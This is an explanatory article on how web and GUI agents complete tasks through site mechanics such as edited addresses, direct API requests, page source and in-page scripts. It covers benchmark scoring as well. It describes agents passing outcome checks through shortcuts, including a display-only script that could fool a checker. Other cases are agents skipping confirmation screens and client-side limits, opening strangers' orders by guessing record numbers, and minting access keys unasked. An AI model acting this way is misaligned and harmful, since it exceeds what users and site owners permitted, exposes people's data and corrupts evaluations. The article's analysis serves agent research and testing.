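# How web and GUI agents complete tasks through site mechanics instead of the intended interface

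## How web pages work and what an agent can do with them

A web agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on websites for a person, such as comparing flight prices, filling in an expense form or filing a bug report. GUI agents do similar work in desktop programs through the graphical user interface of windows, menus and buttons. Both kinds of agent normally have an intended interface, which is the set of visible controls the task's author expected them to use. An agent may also complete a task by a site-mechanics route, using the page's address, the requests it sends, its source text, its scripts or the data it stores. For example, instead of clicking "Next" to see the second page of search results, an agent may change `page=1` to `page=2` in the address and get the same list.

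Completing a task through a site's mechanics can be faster and more reliable than clicking, but it can also skip a step that matters to the user or the site's owner. To tell whether a step was skipped, one has to know what happens between a button click and its effect.

### From a click to the server and back

When a user opens a shop page that lists kettles, the browser (the client) requests an address such as `/kettles?sort=price` from the shop's computer (the server). Here `/kettles` identifies the page, and `sort=price`, after the question mark, is a query parameter, a name and a value that in this case control the order of the list. An ampersand separates one parameter from the next.

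The server replies with HTML, the text that describes the page, and the browser turns it into a live tree of page elements called the document object model, or DOM. Scripts can read this tree and change its structure, style and content, according to MDN's web developer reference, *Document Object Model (DOM)*. The browser draws the page from this tree, so a script that changes the DOM changes what the user sees.

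When the user clicks "Add to basket", the click triggers the button's event handler, a piece of script that runs when something happens to an element. The handler collects the kettle's item number and the quantity and has the browser send them to an endpoint, an address on the server that accepts a particular kind of request and returns data or performs an operation. Simpler sites use an HTML form instead of a script. MDN's *Sending form data* calls a form "nothing more than a convenient user-friendly way to configure an HTTP request". HTTP is the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange messages. The form's `action` setting gives the endpoint, and its `method` setting determines how the data are sent. GET puts the data in the address as query parameters, where the user can see them, while POST puts them in the body of the request, which the browser does not display. By convention, developers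 use GET to fetch something and POST to change something, but nothing forces them to.

The browser also attaches any cookies it has for that site. These are small pieces of data that let the server recognise the user's session. The server looks up the session, checks that the kettle exists and is in stock, records the item in its database and replies, perhaps with the new number of items in the basket. A script on the page writes that number beside the basket icon.

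There are now two records of the basket. The number beside the icon is client-side state, held in the user's browser along with cookies and half-completed forms. The database entry is server-side state and is the site's only lasting record. If someone changes the "1" beside the icon to a "5", the database still lists one kettle, and the "1" comes back when the page reloads.

The same division limits what a control on a page can prevent. In Kansas State University's *Validation*, an age field has a minimum of zero, so when a user enters a negative number, the browser shows an error message and does not submit the form. This stops someone who uses the form normally, but Flavio Copes' *Validate on both client and server* notes that a visitor can delete the restriction with the browser's developer tools, edit a hidden value, or send the request from a command line without loading the page. The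 server receives a request "with no proof it came from your page", according to Flavio Copes' *Never trust submitted input*. Web standards therefore put the real check on the server, and Queensland Government's *Module 4* makes it mandatory there, even if the browser also checks the input.

A greyed-out button is good evidence that the site's designer didn't want users to take an action, but the server may still accept the request. If the developer also enforced the restriction on the server, the server will reject the request of an agent that bypasses the button. If the developer forgot to, the request succeeds, and the site's records now contain something that the page would not have let a person submit.

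### The loop of observation and action

An agent works on a page in a loop. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, which lets the company's Claude models operate a browser, a developer's application sends Claude the user's request and a list of available actions. Claude replies with one or more actions, such as going to an address, clicking on a search box, typing or reading the page. The application runs them in order in its own browser, stopping at the first failure, and returns the results. This repeats until Claude answers in ordinary text. Claude can use the browser only through the application, so the developer decides which actions are possible.

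*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a test for web agents, describes the environment in this loop as a set of states *S*, an action space *A*, a set of observations *O* and a transition function *T*. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the site moves to state *T*(*s*, *a*) and the agent receives a new observation. The agent chooses each action based on the task description, the current observation and the history so far. The full record of a run is its trajectory. The distinction between state and observation is important here because a shop's stock table is part of the state whether or not the agent can see it.

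What the agent can see depends on the form of the observation. A screenshot shows the page roughly as a person sees it. The DOM, given as text, includes the page's underlying structure. The accessibility tree is a reduced version of the DOM that keeps each relevant element's role, text and properties. In WebArena's shop, one line of that tree identifies element 1582 as the "Add to Cart" button, and the agent presses it with the command `click [1582]`.

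Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) note in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that a screenshot leaves out whatever is inside a collapsed menu, while a full DOM can exceed a million tokens, the units of text a model processes. They estimated that a single 20-step task on such pages would cost about $40 with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The accessibility tree avoids most of this expense. Anthropic advises developers to read it before taking a screenshot because it often uses fewer tokens on a typical page.

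### Three action spaces

An agent's action space largely determines which site mechanics it can use. The narrowest common design offers only a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* works this way, with 17 actions for a whole desktop, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a pixel position and typing. Such an agent will most naturally use the intended interface, but it can also use the browser's address bar. Lù and colleagues observe that a "go to address" action merely combines selecting that bar, typing an address and pressing Enter. An agent with a keyboard can perform these steps itself, and it can also open the developer tools. A developer who wants to prevent this has to confine the agent to the rendered page, with no window frame and no browser shortcuts.

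A second design gives the agent the text of the page and an explicit action for going to an address. WebArena's actions include `goto(URL)` as well as clicking, hovering, typing, scrolling and switching tabs. Playwright, a widely used browser-automation project, has an equivalent action among its *Navigation* tools, which loads the page and returns it as a text outline with a reference for each element. Anthropic's browser tool also follows this design in its default setting, which has 27 actions.

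Going to an address sends a GET request, so an agent that can enter addresses can change query parameters and open any endpoint that accepts GET requests, including one that returns data instead of a page. It cannot compose a POST request and needs a button on the page to send one. The agent may also read more than a person would. Anthropic's page-reading action has a setting that includes elements outside the visible part of the page, and WebArena can supply the raw HTML. Anthropic tells developers to refuse any address that is not an ordinary web address, such as one with the `view-source:` prefix, which some browsers use to display a page's HTML.

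The widest design also lets the agent run scripts or use a shell, the command line of a computer. Anthropic's browser tool has four further actions that a developer must switch on: running JavaScript inside the page, listing the requests the page has made, uploading files, and reading the browser's message log. With Nous Research's *Browser Automation* tools, the agent navigates, reads and clicks by writing Python, and a companion tool can send the browser low-level commands about cookies and network traffic.

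When a script in a page sends a request to the same site, the browser normally attaches the user's cookies, but a command in a separate shell has no session with the site unless the agent obtains one.

| Action space | Edited address | Page source | Direct request | Script in the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and typing inside the rendered page only | No | No | No | No |
| Screen, mouse and keyboard on a full desktop | Yes, by typing in the address bar | Yes, through the browser's menus | Yes, through developer tools | Yes, through developer tools |
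| Page text plus "go to address" | Yes | Partly, depending on the observation | GET only | No |
| Script in the page | Yes | Yes | Yes, normally with the user's session | Yes |
| Shell | Yes, in a separate request | Yes, after fetching the page | Yes, without the session by default | Only if the shell can control the browser |

Product labels are a weak guide to which of these rows apply to an agent. Anthropic says Claude typically uses a shell tool alongside the screen-and-mouse tool, and Anthropic's introductory example declares both. So an agent that a developer describes as "using the computer like a person" may have the broadest set of routes available.

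### Outcome checks

Some tests that preceded WebArena compared an agent's actions with a reference list and penalised any difference, so an agent could lose marks for reaching the right page through a different menu. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena to test functional correctness, their term for whether the run achieved the goal.

WebArena consists of working copies of common kinds of website, which researchers run on their own machines. It has a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for software projects and an administration site for an online store, plus a map, a calculator, a notepad and reference works such as Wikipedia. The agent starts each task already logged in through a stored cookie. After a task that changes data, researchers can restart the site from its original image. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. In some, the agent must find information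 ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"), and in others it must reach a certain page or create or change something.

For information tasks, the checker compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, looks for certain words, or has a language model judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. For other tasks, a small program finds the relevant content on the site through a database query, a call to the site's API or a script that reads the page, then checks that content for the required properties. For example, if the task is to post a question about cars to the New York forum, the program finds the latest post, checks that its URL belongs to that forum and looks for the required words.

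These are essentially outcome checks, based on the answer or the resulting state rather than how the agent got there, although the formal definition also lets a checker inspect intermediate states. Zhou and colleagues chose this approach because a complex task usually has several valid paths. For example, the task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" passes if the browser ends at a GitLab address whose query parameter names the right user. An agent can get there through the menus or by typing the address, and it passes either way.

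The best agent in the 2023 paper, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for the human participants. Scores have since risen, and Steel.dev's public tracker lists a system at 68.0% in October 2025.

A later revision, *WebArena Verified*, checks more of the process. It audited all 812 tasks and repaired faulty checkers. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, the documentation for the revised test, tasks that involve reaching a page or changing data now typically require evidence from the network trace, the log of requests and responses during the run. This makes scoring less sensitive to changes in a page's layout, but it also allows fewer ways to complete a task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compared a browser agent with one that calls site interfaces directly, and had to build a common scoring system because the network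 check requires a specific request generated by a browser. However, a click and a script inside the page can produce the same entry in the trace, so the check is better at separating browser traffic from outside traffic than clicks from scripts.

### One kettle, five routes

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Put the cheapest in-stock kettle in the basket." The cheapest kettle in this invented shop costs £14 but has sold out. The cheapest one in stock costs £17 and has item number 4471.

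When the agent works by clicking, it opens the kettle category, ticks "In stock", chooses "Price: low to high" and presses "Add to basket" on the first result. It uses only visible controls, which send the requests. Along the way, it encounters the same information a shopper would, including a note that the kettle is refurbished or comes without a plug.

The agent edits the address and goes straight to `/kettles?in_stock=1&sort=price_asc`. The server does the same filtering and sorting and returns the same page. The agent has replaced two controls with query parameters, but the basket is still empty, so it finishes with an ordinary click.

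An agent can bypass the page by sending a request directly to the server. For example, a POST to `/basket/add` with the data `item=4471&quantity=1` changes the server-side basket at once, though an open tab may keep showing an empty basket until it reloads. The agent needs the item number and the user's session. If it sends the request from a shell without the session cookie, the server may well accept it and put the item in a new, anonymous basket that the user will never see.

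An agent that reads the page's HTML source may find each kettle's item number and exact stock count, and perhaps the details of kettles the page hasn't displayed yet. It can use these to work out that 4471 is the right one. Reading the source doesn't change the basket, so the agent must still add the item another way.

An agent can use the same scripting tool to operate a page's controls or to change only what the page displays. One script might go through the product elements in the DOM, skip those marked "sold out", find the lowest price and trigger that product's "Add to basket" button. The page's handler then runs and the server receives its usual request. Another script might write "1" beside the basket icon, which changes only the display, so the shop has no record of an added product.

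Whether a route was a sound way to do the job depends on what the user wanted and what the site's owner permits, and an outcome check measures neither. If the checker looks for one item numbered 4471 in the user's basket on the server, the clicks, the edited address, the direct request with the right session and the script that triggered the button all pass. The script that only wrote a "1" on the page fails, but it would pass a checker that read the number from the page the agent left open.

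## Changing the address instead of using the page's controls

Editing the address is the easiest indirect route for an agent because it needs no script or shell. The agent can also infer much of what a page will show from its address, which often contains readable words.

### The parts of an address

Suppose a customer of the kettle shop is looking through her past orders, and her browser shows this address:

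`https://shop.example/account/orders?status=delivered&sort=date_desc&page=3&per_page=20`

The scheme, `https`, specifies the protocol the browser should use. The host, `shop.example`, identifies the server that will receive the request, and the path, `/account/orders`, identifies a page or collection on it. The four query parameters select delivered orders, newest first, third page, with 20 to a page. When she opens a single order, the address changes to `https://shop.example/account/orders/58213`, where 58213 is the identifier under which the shop stores that order. Some sites put the identifier in a query parameter instead, as in `?order=58213`.

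According to Nottingham's *URI Design and Ownership*, the scheme defines the general structure of a URI (the technical term that covers web addresses) and commonly leaves the finer structure to the address's owner. The shop could have used `p=3` or `offset=40` for the same page, and no standard specifies which names this server accepts. The agent has to learn them from the site, for example by ticking a filter once and seeing how the address changes. On some sites the address doesn't change because a script in the page keeps the filter in memory, so the agent has nothing in the address to edit.

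### Four edits

The simplest change is to enter the address of a known page. An agent that has seen `/account/orders` can return there from anywhere on the site without opening the account menu. This shortens navigation, which may not be the hard part of the task. *WebNavigator* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves the right page of a site and works out a path to it. In its WebArena runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 12.4% of the failures came from choosing the wrong page or no page. Another 58.7% came after the agent had reached the right page, for example when it gave a wrong answer or missed a constraint.

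An agent can also change a sort or filter by editing the address. Replacing `sort=date_desc` with `sort=total_desc` puts the most expensive order first. This saves more steps where a site has several dependent menus, a calendar or a slider. The agent in *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) uses direct navigation to recover when it gets stuck. Many sites put the location in the path and the filters in the query parameters, so one page load can replace a chain of filter clicks. The paper attributes much of the agent's saving in tool calls to this, though it works cleanly only when the address matches the site's real structure.

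Raising the page size from `per_page=20` to `per_page=200` can save the most work of any of these edits. The last edit, changing the record number from order 58213 to order 58212, can do the most harm.

### 200 orders in one request

A customer asks an agent how much she has spent on delivered orders. The 200 orders are listed 20 to a page, so an agent that clicks "Next" has to do so nine times and read ten pages. It could instead edit the address to `page=1&per_page=200` and read all the orders on one page. If the agent is on page 3 when it does this, it has to change both values, because leaving `page=3` in place would request orders 401 to 600 and return an empty list.

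The saving depends on how much content repeats on every page. Suppose the menus and footer take 2,000 tokens and each order takes 60. Ten pages of 20 orders then use 10 × (2,000 + 20 × 60) = 32,000 tokens, while one long page with all 200 uses 2,000 + 200 × 60 = 14,000. The orders account for 12,000 tokens in both cases. The gap widens if the application resends all earlier pages to the model at every step, as a simple agent loop does. The model then processes one page at the first step, two at the second and so on up to ten, for a total of 55 pages or 176,000 tokens.

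One request can also give a more accurate answer. If a parcel arrives while the agent is between pages 1 and 2, a new order joins the top of the list and pushes the last order on page 1 onto page 2, where the agent counts it again. If an order drops off the list instead, the agent misses one.

But many servers limit the page size. If this shop allows at most 100, it may return 100 orders with no error message, and the agent will report a total that covers only half of them. If the server ignores `per_page`, the agent gets 20 orders on a page that looks normal. The agent can catch both problems by comparing the number of orders it received with the order count at the top of the list, or by checking for a "Next" link. With a limit of 100, it needs two requests instead of ten.

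### Where an edited address fails

A server can also ignore a filter without reporting an error. If an agent looking for the cheapest in-stock kettle writes `instock=1` where the shop expects `in_stock=1`, the server may discard the unknown parameter and return every kettle, with the sold-out £14 one at the top. After editing the address, the agent should check that the "In stock" box on the page is ticked, because the address shows only what the agent requested, not whether the server applied it.

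Agents also invent addresses, by analogy with other sites or from patterns in their training data. A guess that produces a "page not found" error wastes one step, but one that opens the wrong page is worse because the agent may answer from it. W3C's *The use of Metadata in URIs* (2006), a draft from the web's main standards body, gives an example of guessing an address. Bob sees an advertisement for a Chicago weather page at an address ending in `/weather/Chicago`, and guesses that `/weather/Boston` will work too. It may, but the site's owner has vouched only for the Chicago address, so the Boston page might not exist or might show an old forecast. The draft advises guessing "only when the consequences of an incorrect guess are acceptable".

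A form can remove the need to guess an address. If the site has a city-lookup form that uses GET, its HTML gives the endpoint and the parameter's name, and the owner has declared support for every address that follows the pattern `/cityweather?city=...`. The draft adds that the form should come from the same owner as the addresses it produces. By the same reasoning, a menu offering 20, 50 or 100 orders a page is good evidence that the owner supports `per_page=100`, but no evidence of support for `per_page=200`.

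Under the draft, people may guess what an address means, but software must not depend on such a guess unless a standard or the owner's documentation supports it. The draft's reason is that software lasts a long time and spreads widely, so its assumptions cause bugs and put pressure on site owners to keep their addresses unchanged. An AI agent doesn't clearly belong to either group. An agent that tries one address and checks the result is acting much as Bob did, but if a developer saves that address pattern as a routine for thousands of later runs, the routine becomes the kind of dependency the draft warns against.

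Quint (2007) announced in *Approved TAG finding* that the W3C had approved a final version in January 2007. In *Comments on TAG finding "The use of Metadata in URIs"*, Jacobs (2007), a W3C colleague, wrote that he had expected a more prominent warning and suggested telling people that they take responsibility for any meaning they read into an address. The line about acceptable consequences is therefore best treated as wording from the drafts, though it is still sensible advice.

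Some pages depend on what the user did before reaching them. In a checkout, the server may require a delivery address before it shows the payment page, so an agent that jumps straight to `/checkout/payment` may land on an error or an empty basket. Travel sites often put a temporary search number in the page address, and that address stops working when the search expires. Loading a new address also discards unsaved text in the current page's forms.

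The most serious failure happens when an agent opens an address that changes data as it loads. A developer who ignores the convention about GET may have built `/orders/58213/cancel` so that opening it cancels the order. An agent that guesses this address, perhaps hoping to read the cancellation terms, hasn't seen the "Cancel order" label it would have read before following a link, and the page may not ask for confirmation. By Bob's rule, guessing is reasonable for addresses that look like lists or searches, but not for any that contain a word like "cancel", "delete" or "confirm".

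### Filters and record numbers

Changing `sort` or `status` reorders or filters a list the customer is already allowed to see, which she could also do from the page's menus. Changing the order number from 58213 to 58214 requests a different record, which probably belongs to someone else if the shop numbers its orders in sequence.

A server should refuse to show an order unless it belongs to the logged-in customer. If the server checks only that somebody is logged in, it will show the stranger's name, address and purchases. Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. In an earlier version of the W3C draft, Mendelsohn and Williams (2006) gave the example of a bank that puts account numbers in its web addresses. A dishonest worker at an internet provider could read those numbers in his traffic logs and, if the bank's access controls were faulty, guess the web addresses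 of other accounts. Mendelsohn and Williams advised site owners to keep confidential information out of web addresses.

An agent can expose the same flaw without bad intent. If a customer asks for "the order after 58213", the agent might add one to the number in the address, even though the customer's next order is 58377. The page loads without an error, so the agent has no sign that it has opened someone else's record. Even if the law treats such access as unauthorised, the agent may already have copied the stranger's details into its answer.

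The risk of editing an address depends on whose data the server will return, not on how the edit looks. Changing `customer=1042` to `customer=1043` looks like changing a filter but opens another person's account, while moving from product 4471 to product 4472 only shows another item in a public catalogue. An agent can avoid most of the risk by taking private record numbers only from links on the user's own pages and never working them out by counting.

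### How often agents go straight to an address

For *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 109 tasks from members of the public, ran two randomly chosen models on each on the live web, and asked the same people to mark the steps that went wrong. One recurring problem was direct navigation, which they define as choosing a site for the task and opening it without first running a Google search. This can slow the agent down if the chosen site is harder to use than those a search would have found.

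An automatic grouping of the feedback put 77 of 218 examples (35.3%) under "Direct URL navigation attempts". A separate, finer grouping put 44 (20.2%) under "URL error references". The same lists include labels such as "Goal completion without failures", so neither figure is a failure rate. The 35.3% means only that direct navigation came up often in the feedback.

Anupam and colleagues then gave five models 100 trivia questions each. In 428 of the 500 runs, the agent searched Google, and in one it went straight to Wikipedia. The other runs either failed or answered without searching. The agents behaved differently on 220 tasks involving the travel site Expedia, which reliably blocked them with a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The share of these runs in which the agent tried a direct link ranged from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 98% for OpenAI's o4-mini. o4-mini also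 tried Expedia's mobile version in 59% of its runs and tried a version for another country in 29%, which usually means changing the host.

The contrast suggests that agents turn to addresses when a page blocks them, but the two sets of tasks also differ because every Expedia task named the site, which made opening its address a natural step with or without a captcha. And o4-mini itself judged which strategies each run contained. The study also provides little evidence about address edits within a site, since it counted agents choosing a website, not agents changing a filter or page size.

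### What tests allow

Test designers have mostly worried about agents leaving the site. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and lists over-reliance on keyword search among the weaknesses of current agents. The rules on OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* require each task to start from the specified website rather than Google Search, because an agent that uses another site may face an easier or harder task. This requirement doesn't mention changing `sort=` in the address once the agent is on the specified site.

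Google DeepMind interpreted the rule more strictly in *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), as also barring a navigation tool that switches directly to an alternative site. For its Online-Mind2Web runs, Google therefore removed the "search" and "navigate" actions and deleted every sentence about them from the model's instructions. The model completed 69.0% of the tasks, as judged by a majority vote of three people on each run.

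Removing "navigate" kept the agent from jumping to other sites, but it also took away the easy way to edit an address on the right site. The 69.0% therefore measures how well the model uses a site's visible controls, but not how well it would do with its usual actions, which include "navigate". The removal does keep the test's difficulty levels meaningful. OSU NLP Group calls a task easy if a person needed up to five steps and hard if they needed eleven or more, and an agent that can write the filters into the address might finish a "hard" task in two.

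A score obtained this way is only comparable with others from the same set-up. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), Gemini scored 69.0% on the official leaderboard and OpenAI's Operator scored 61.3%. When the browser company Browserbase ran both companies' models in the same set-up, Gemini scored 65.7% and OpenAI's model 44.3%. Gemini's lead grew from about 8 points to 21. Several things differed between the two comparisons, so the navigation rule can't explain the whole change, but the change is large enough to make small gaps on a leaderboard hard to interpret.

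*WebFovea* (2026) describes an early version of its agent that could go to any address. When the developers audited a run of 70 tasks, they found 692 uses of that action, almost ten per task. The agent had queried data interfaces directly on 18 tasks and visited search engines on 21, and 58% of its correct answers came from such shortcuts. Under an outcome check, all of those answers would have counted as evidence of the agent's skill with web pages.

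The developers responded by removing the agent's ability to navigate by address, run scripts or send direct requests, and by rejecting browser shortcuts such as Ctrl+1. They also instructed the agent to set filters through the page's own controls. The test's organisers reviewed the results by hand and deducted nothing. The drawback of the ban is that it blocks a harmless change of sort order through the address as well as a query to an outside database.

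Other 2026 work differs in how much it restricts the agent's use of addresses. *ANGLER* (2026), a security test, keeps the "go to address" action but limits it to the current task's website, so the agent can still change a filter by editing the address. SuperBrowser has a similar restriction, with exceptions for login and content-delivery services, and refuses to open general search engines. Its developers say that the agent otherwise handles every hard task by going through search results. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) checks each address against a policy before opening it. *SkillAny* (2026) leaves the action unrestricted in its WebArena experiments but gives it to every method it compares, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much of any score came from edited addresses. Limiting the agent to one site also doesn't stop it from changing a record number in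 the address to open someone else's order, since that order is on the same site.

Running the same tasks under different rules would show how much an action contributes. *EverydayBench* (2026) reports a related comparison, in which OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 25 tasks twice, once with only web search and once with full use of the browser. With the browser, the agent sorted, filtered and changed site preferences instead of retrieving a fixed address. It passed eight tasks (32.0%) either way, and its average marks were 77.4 with search and 78.4 with the browser. Operating the page therefore added almost nothing to the score on these tasks, though the number of passes is small and web search isn't the same as address editing.

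## Calling a site's programming interfaces

An agent that edits a page's address usually gets back a page designed for a person, with menus and buttons. Many sites also have an application programming interface (API), a set of endpoints for programs to use. For example, when the kettle shop's customer opens her order history, a script in the page may request `/api/orders?status=delivered` and receive the orders as JSON, a text format of named values such as `"total": 17.00`. The script draws the list on the screen. An agent that sends the same request gets the values directly, and it may be able to place or cancel an order through other endpoints without pressing a button.

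### Finding an endpoint and repeating its request

The simplest way to find an endpoint is to read the site's documentation. Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, use GitLab's entry for `GET /api/{id}/commits` as an example. This endpoint lists the changes saved to a project, and the entry gives its address pattern, parameters and reply format. The agent replaces `{id}` with the project's name, sends the request and counts the changes by a particular person. Documentation for a large API won't fit in the model's prompt, so for sites with more than 100 endpoints, Song and colleagues gave the agent a one-line description of each endpoint and a tool for looking up the full entry.

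If there is no documentation, the agent can look at the requests a page makes. Craft, a software company whose AI agents can operate a browser, presents this as a feature. In its example, a user wants the sick-leave days of 25 employees from a personnel website. The agent clicks through to one employee's record and finds in the browser's request log that the page fetched `/api/v1/employees/132/time-off`. It works out that 132 is the employee's number, gets the other numbers from a staff-directory endpoint and tests the pattern with one call. Then it requests all 25 records at once. The agent's script runs inside the page, so the browser attaches the user's cookies and the agent needs no password or key.

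Fabric's *API discovery* describes the same method for another company's agents. There, the user asks the agent to find the API. According to Craft, users don't need to ask, because its agent often switches by itself when it detects that it is clicking through many similar items.

Craft, the vendor, claims that this is often 100 times faster and that the sick-leave task went from about four minutes to about two seconds, but it doesn't explain how it measured these figures. The two seconds also appear to cover only the 25 parallel requests, not the first click, the search through the log or the test call.

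Requests that change data are harder to copy. The agent has to reproduce the body of the request as well as its address, and many sites also require a token, a temporary code that the page includes to show that the request came from the site itself. One click may also send several requests. Cancelling an order might send one request to change its status and another to refund the customer, and an agent that repeats only the first cancels the order without issuing the refund. Testing the call is also a problem because it cancels a real order.

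The log also shows only the endpoints that somebody's clicks have triggered. *APISENSOR* (2026), which presents a system for finding endpoints in traffic logs, relied on people using each application in ordinary ways, so some endpoints may not appear in its logs. An agent that has watched a single click knows much less, and could easily miss an endpoint that checks whether an order can still be cancelled.

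### Documented APIs and APIs the user offered

An owner who documents an API tells developers what each endpoint does, and often how frequently they may call it and when it will change. The owner of an undocumented API makes no such commitment. They built it for the site's own pages and can rename an endpoint at any time, as long as they update those pages too. Craft lists "stable API contracts" among the advantages of calling endpoints directly, but that describes a documented API better than one an agent found in a log.

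*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that collects sites' internal endpoints from browser traffic and shares them between agents. The paper notes that the marketplace RapidAPI offers more than 40,000 official APIs but doesn't cover the many sites that publish none. Sharing endpoints saves each agent from having to find them itself, but it also makes many agents depend on addresses whose owners never agreed to support them. The W3C draft on web addresses warned against this kind of dependency.

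Whether the user offered the API is separate from whether the site's owner documented it. A shop manager might give an agent the shop's documentation and a key that only allows it to read orders, so the agent knows which API to use and what it may do there. Or the manager might tell the agent to look for an endpoint in the network traffic, as Craft recommends for repetitive work. The manager has then approved the use of an undocumented API, but the site's owner hasn't. Conversely, GitLab documents its API for anyone to use, but an agent that creates a new access key in the user's account settings without asking has given itself a permission the user didn't offer.

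In Craft's example, the user tells the agent to "click through all employees", and the agent clicks on only one. The user probably cares about the spreadsheet, not the clicking. However, the spreadsheet also contains each person's department and job title, which Craft describes as a bonus. The user may not have wanted to collect these extra personal details in a file about sick leave.

### Browsing, API calls and a mixture of both

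Song and colleagues provided the APIs to the agent, so their results show how well an agent can use an API, but not how well it finds one or how often it would look for one. They ran three agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on WebArena's 812 tasks. The browsing agent read the accessibility tree and used the page's controls. The API agent had no browser and wrote Python code to call the endpoints. The hybrid agent could choose between code and browsing at every step.

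| Site | Endpoints | Browsing | API only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 (same set) | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum (Reddit copy) | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks on several sites | – | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | – | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

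The hybrid agent beat the browsing agent by 24.1 percentage points. The project page for *Beyond Browsing* lists an earlier hybrid score of 35.8%, a gain of 21 points over the browsing agent. The two versions differ only in the forum result, which rose from 28.3% to 51.9%.

The API agent did best on GitLab and the map, where the documentation is good and the endpoints cover most of what the tasks require. The map has only 53 endpoints, so a site doesn't need many for the agent to do well. The two shop sites share 556 endpoints with fairly detailed documentation, but these lack some functions, such as adding an item to a wish list. On the administration site, the API agent did slightly worse than the browsing agent.

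An agent needs documentation as well as endpoints because a wrong parameter name or header can make a request fail. The forum had no documentation, so Song and colleagues had GPT-4o write some from the site's code. The forum also had only 18 endpoints, and they added 13 more, including one for voting on posts. This raised the API agent's score there from 9.4% to 18.9%. The hybrid agent's 51.9% on the forum also relied on the enlarged API, so it partly reflects work that an agent couldn't count on when using someone else's live site, where it can't read the server's code or add missing endpoints.

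Song and colleagues also examined the API agent's performance on 100 randomly chosen tasks, half of which were impossible through the API alone. Of the other 50, the agent completed 33, misunderstood 6 and made faulty calls on 11. The solvable tasks needed 2.1 API calls on average, but across WebArena the agent took 7.8 steps per task, mostly to look up documentation, fix its own errors and check its results.

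In one task on the administration site, the agent had to delete all the negative reviews of a pair of running shorts. The API had no endpoint for reviews, and the browsing agent needed too many steps. The hybrid agent succeeded by getting the product's address through the API, then reading and deleting the reviews on the page. But an agent with access to an API doesn't always use it. The API agent needed one call to find the email address of a GitLab project's most active contributor, while the hybrid agent only tried browsing and ran out of steps.

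The browsing agent also couldn't run Python, so some of the gain may come from filtering and counting in code. Language models often count more reliably with code than by reading through entries.

### Newer models and tools that agents build

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reran the hybrid agent with five models from 2025, leaving out tasks that involve several sites. The API helped all five, so the benefit was not limited to GPT-4o. GPT-5's score rose from 36.5% to 49.9%, and the smaller GPT-5-mini's doubled from 19.3% to 38.9%.

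In the same study, however, GPT-5 scored 52.9% without an API in a different agent framework, WALT, which also shows the model screenshots. The frameworks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result suggests that the API partly made up for the hybrid agent's weak browsing. The API averaged 437 tools per site, and searching through them increased the tokens and steps the hybrid agent used.

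Other researchers have had agents build their own tools for sites with no documented API. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), these tools are Python functions that operate the browser, though the paper calls them APIs. The system proposes a small task on a site, practises it, turns a successful attempt into a function and tests the function. After 160 rounds on each site, GPT-4o's WebArena score rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. The functions worked about as well as human-made APIs on sites with poor or moderate API support, but less well on GitLab and the map site. Practice on a live site can have real effects, so the researchers instructed the agent to avoid actions such as creating accounts or contacting people.

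*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds tools from functions that a site already provides, such as search, sorting and comments. One agent demonstrates the function by clicking, and another turns the recording into a script, replacing clicks with an edited URL where it can. A test run then checks the script. To find the cheapest blue kayak on a classifieds site, an agent can call `search(query='blue kayak', category='Boats', sort_by='price')` instead of taking at least eight steps through the interface. WALT completed 50.1% of WebArena's tasks.

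Lou and colleagues found that tools made by models are less dependable than human-made APIs. With WALT's tools, GPT-5's score fell from 52.9% to 50.9%, while the much weaker GPT-5-nano improved from 24.4% to 28.6%. They conclude that such tools consistently help only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the one that made them. In a smaller test on two sites, with tools made by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini gained four to six points and GPT-5 gained about one. Many of SkillWeaver's tools were so specific that no agent used them.

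When one of these tools works by clicking, the page's scripts and any checks in them still run, but the agent sees only the tool's result, not each page along the way. WALT's instructions for making tools prohibit conditional steps, so a tool recorded on an order that showed no warning has no step for handling warnings. If an unexpected dialog stops the script, WALT can pass the task to a new agent, but a script that accepts every dialog will continue.

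Site owners could avoid this problem by supplying the tools themselves. Under WebMCP, a proposal that Lou and colleagues include in their comparison, a page offers agents JavaScript functions, and the owner can build the necessary checks into each one. In *Position*, Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for a layer of defined actions called Web Verbs, because clicks and keystrokes are brittle and hard to verify.

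### What the agent skips along with the page

A confirmation screen gives the agent and the user a last chance to notice a mistake, such as a wrong delivery address or an unexpected total. A direct call skips that screen, and the server acts as soon as it accepts the request. The agent can also miss warnings, because the page's script often generates them from data it has already loaded, and the server doesn't repeat them in its reply. Limits that only the page enforces, such as five kettles per customer, no longer apply.

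Lù and colleagues add that an agent using a key with elevated rights can bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication. Even an agent using the customer's ordinary session can miss a "re-enter your password" box that exists only in the page.

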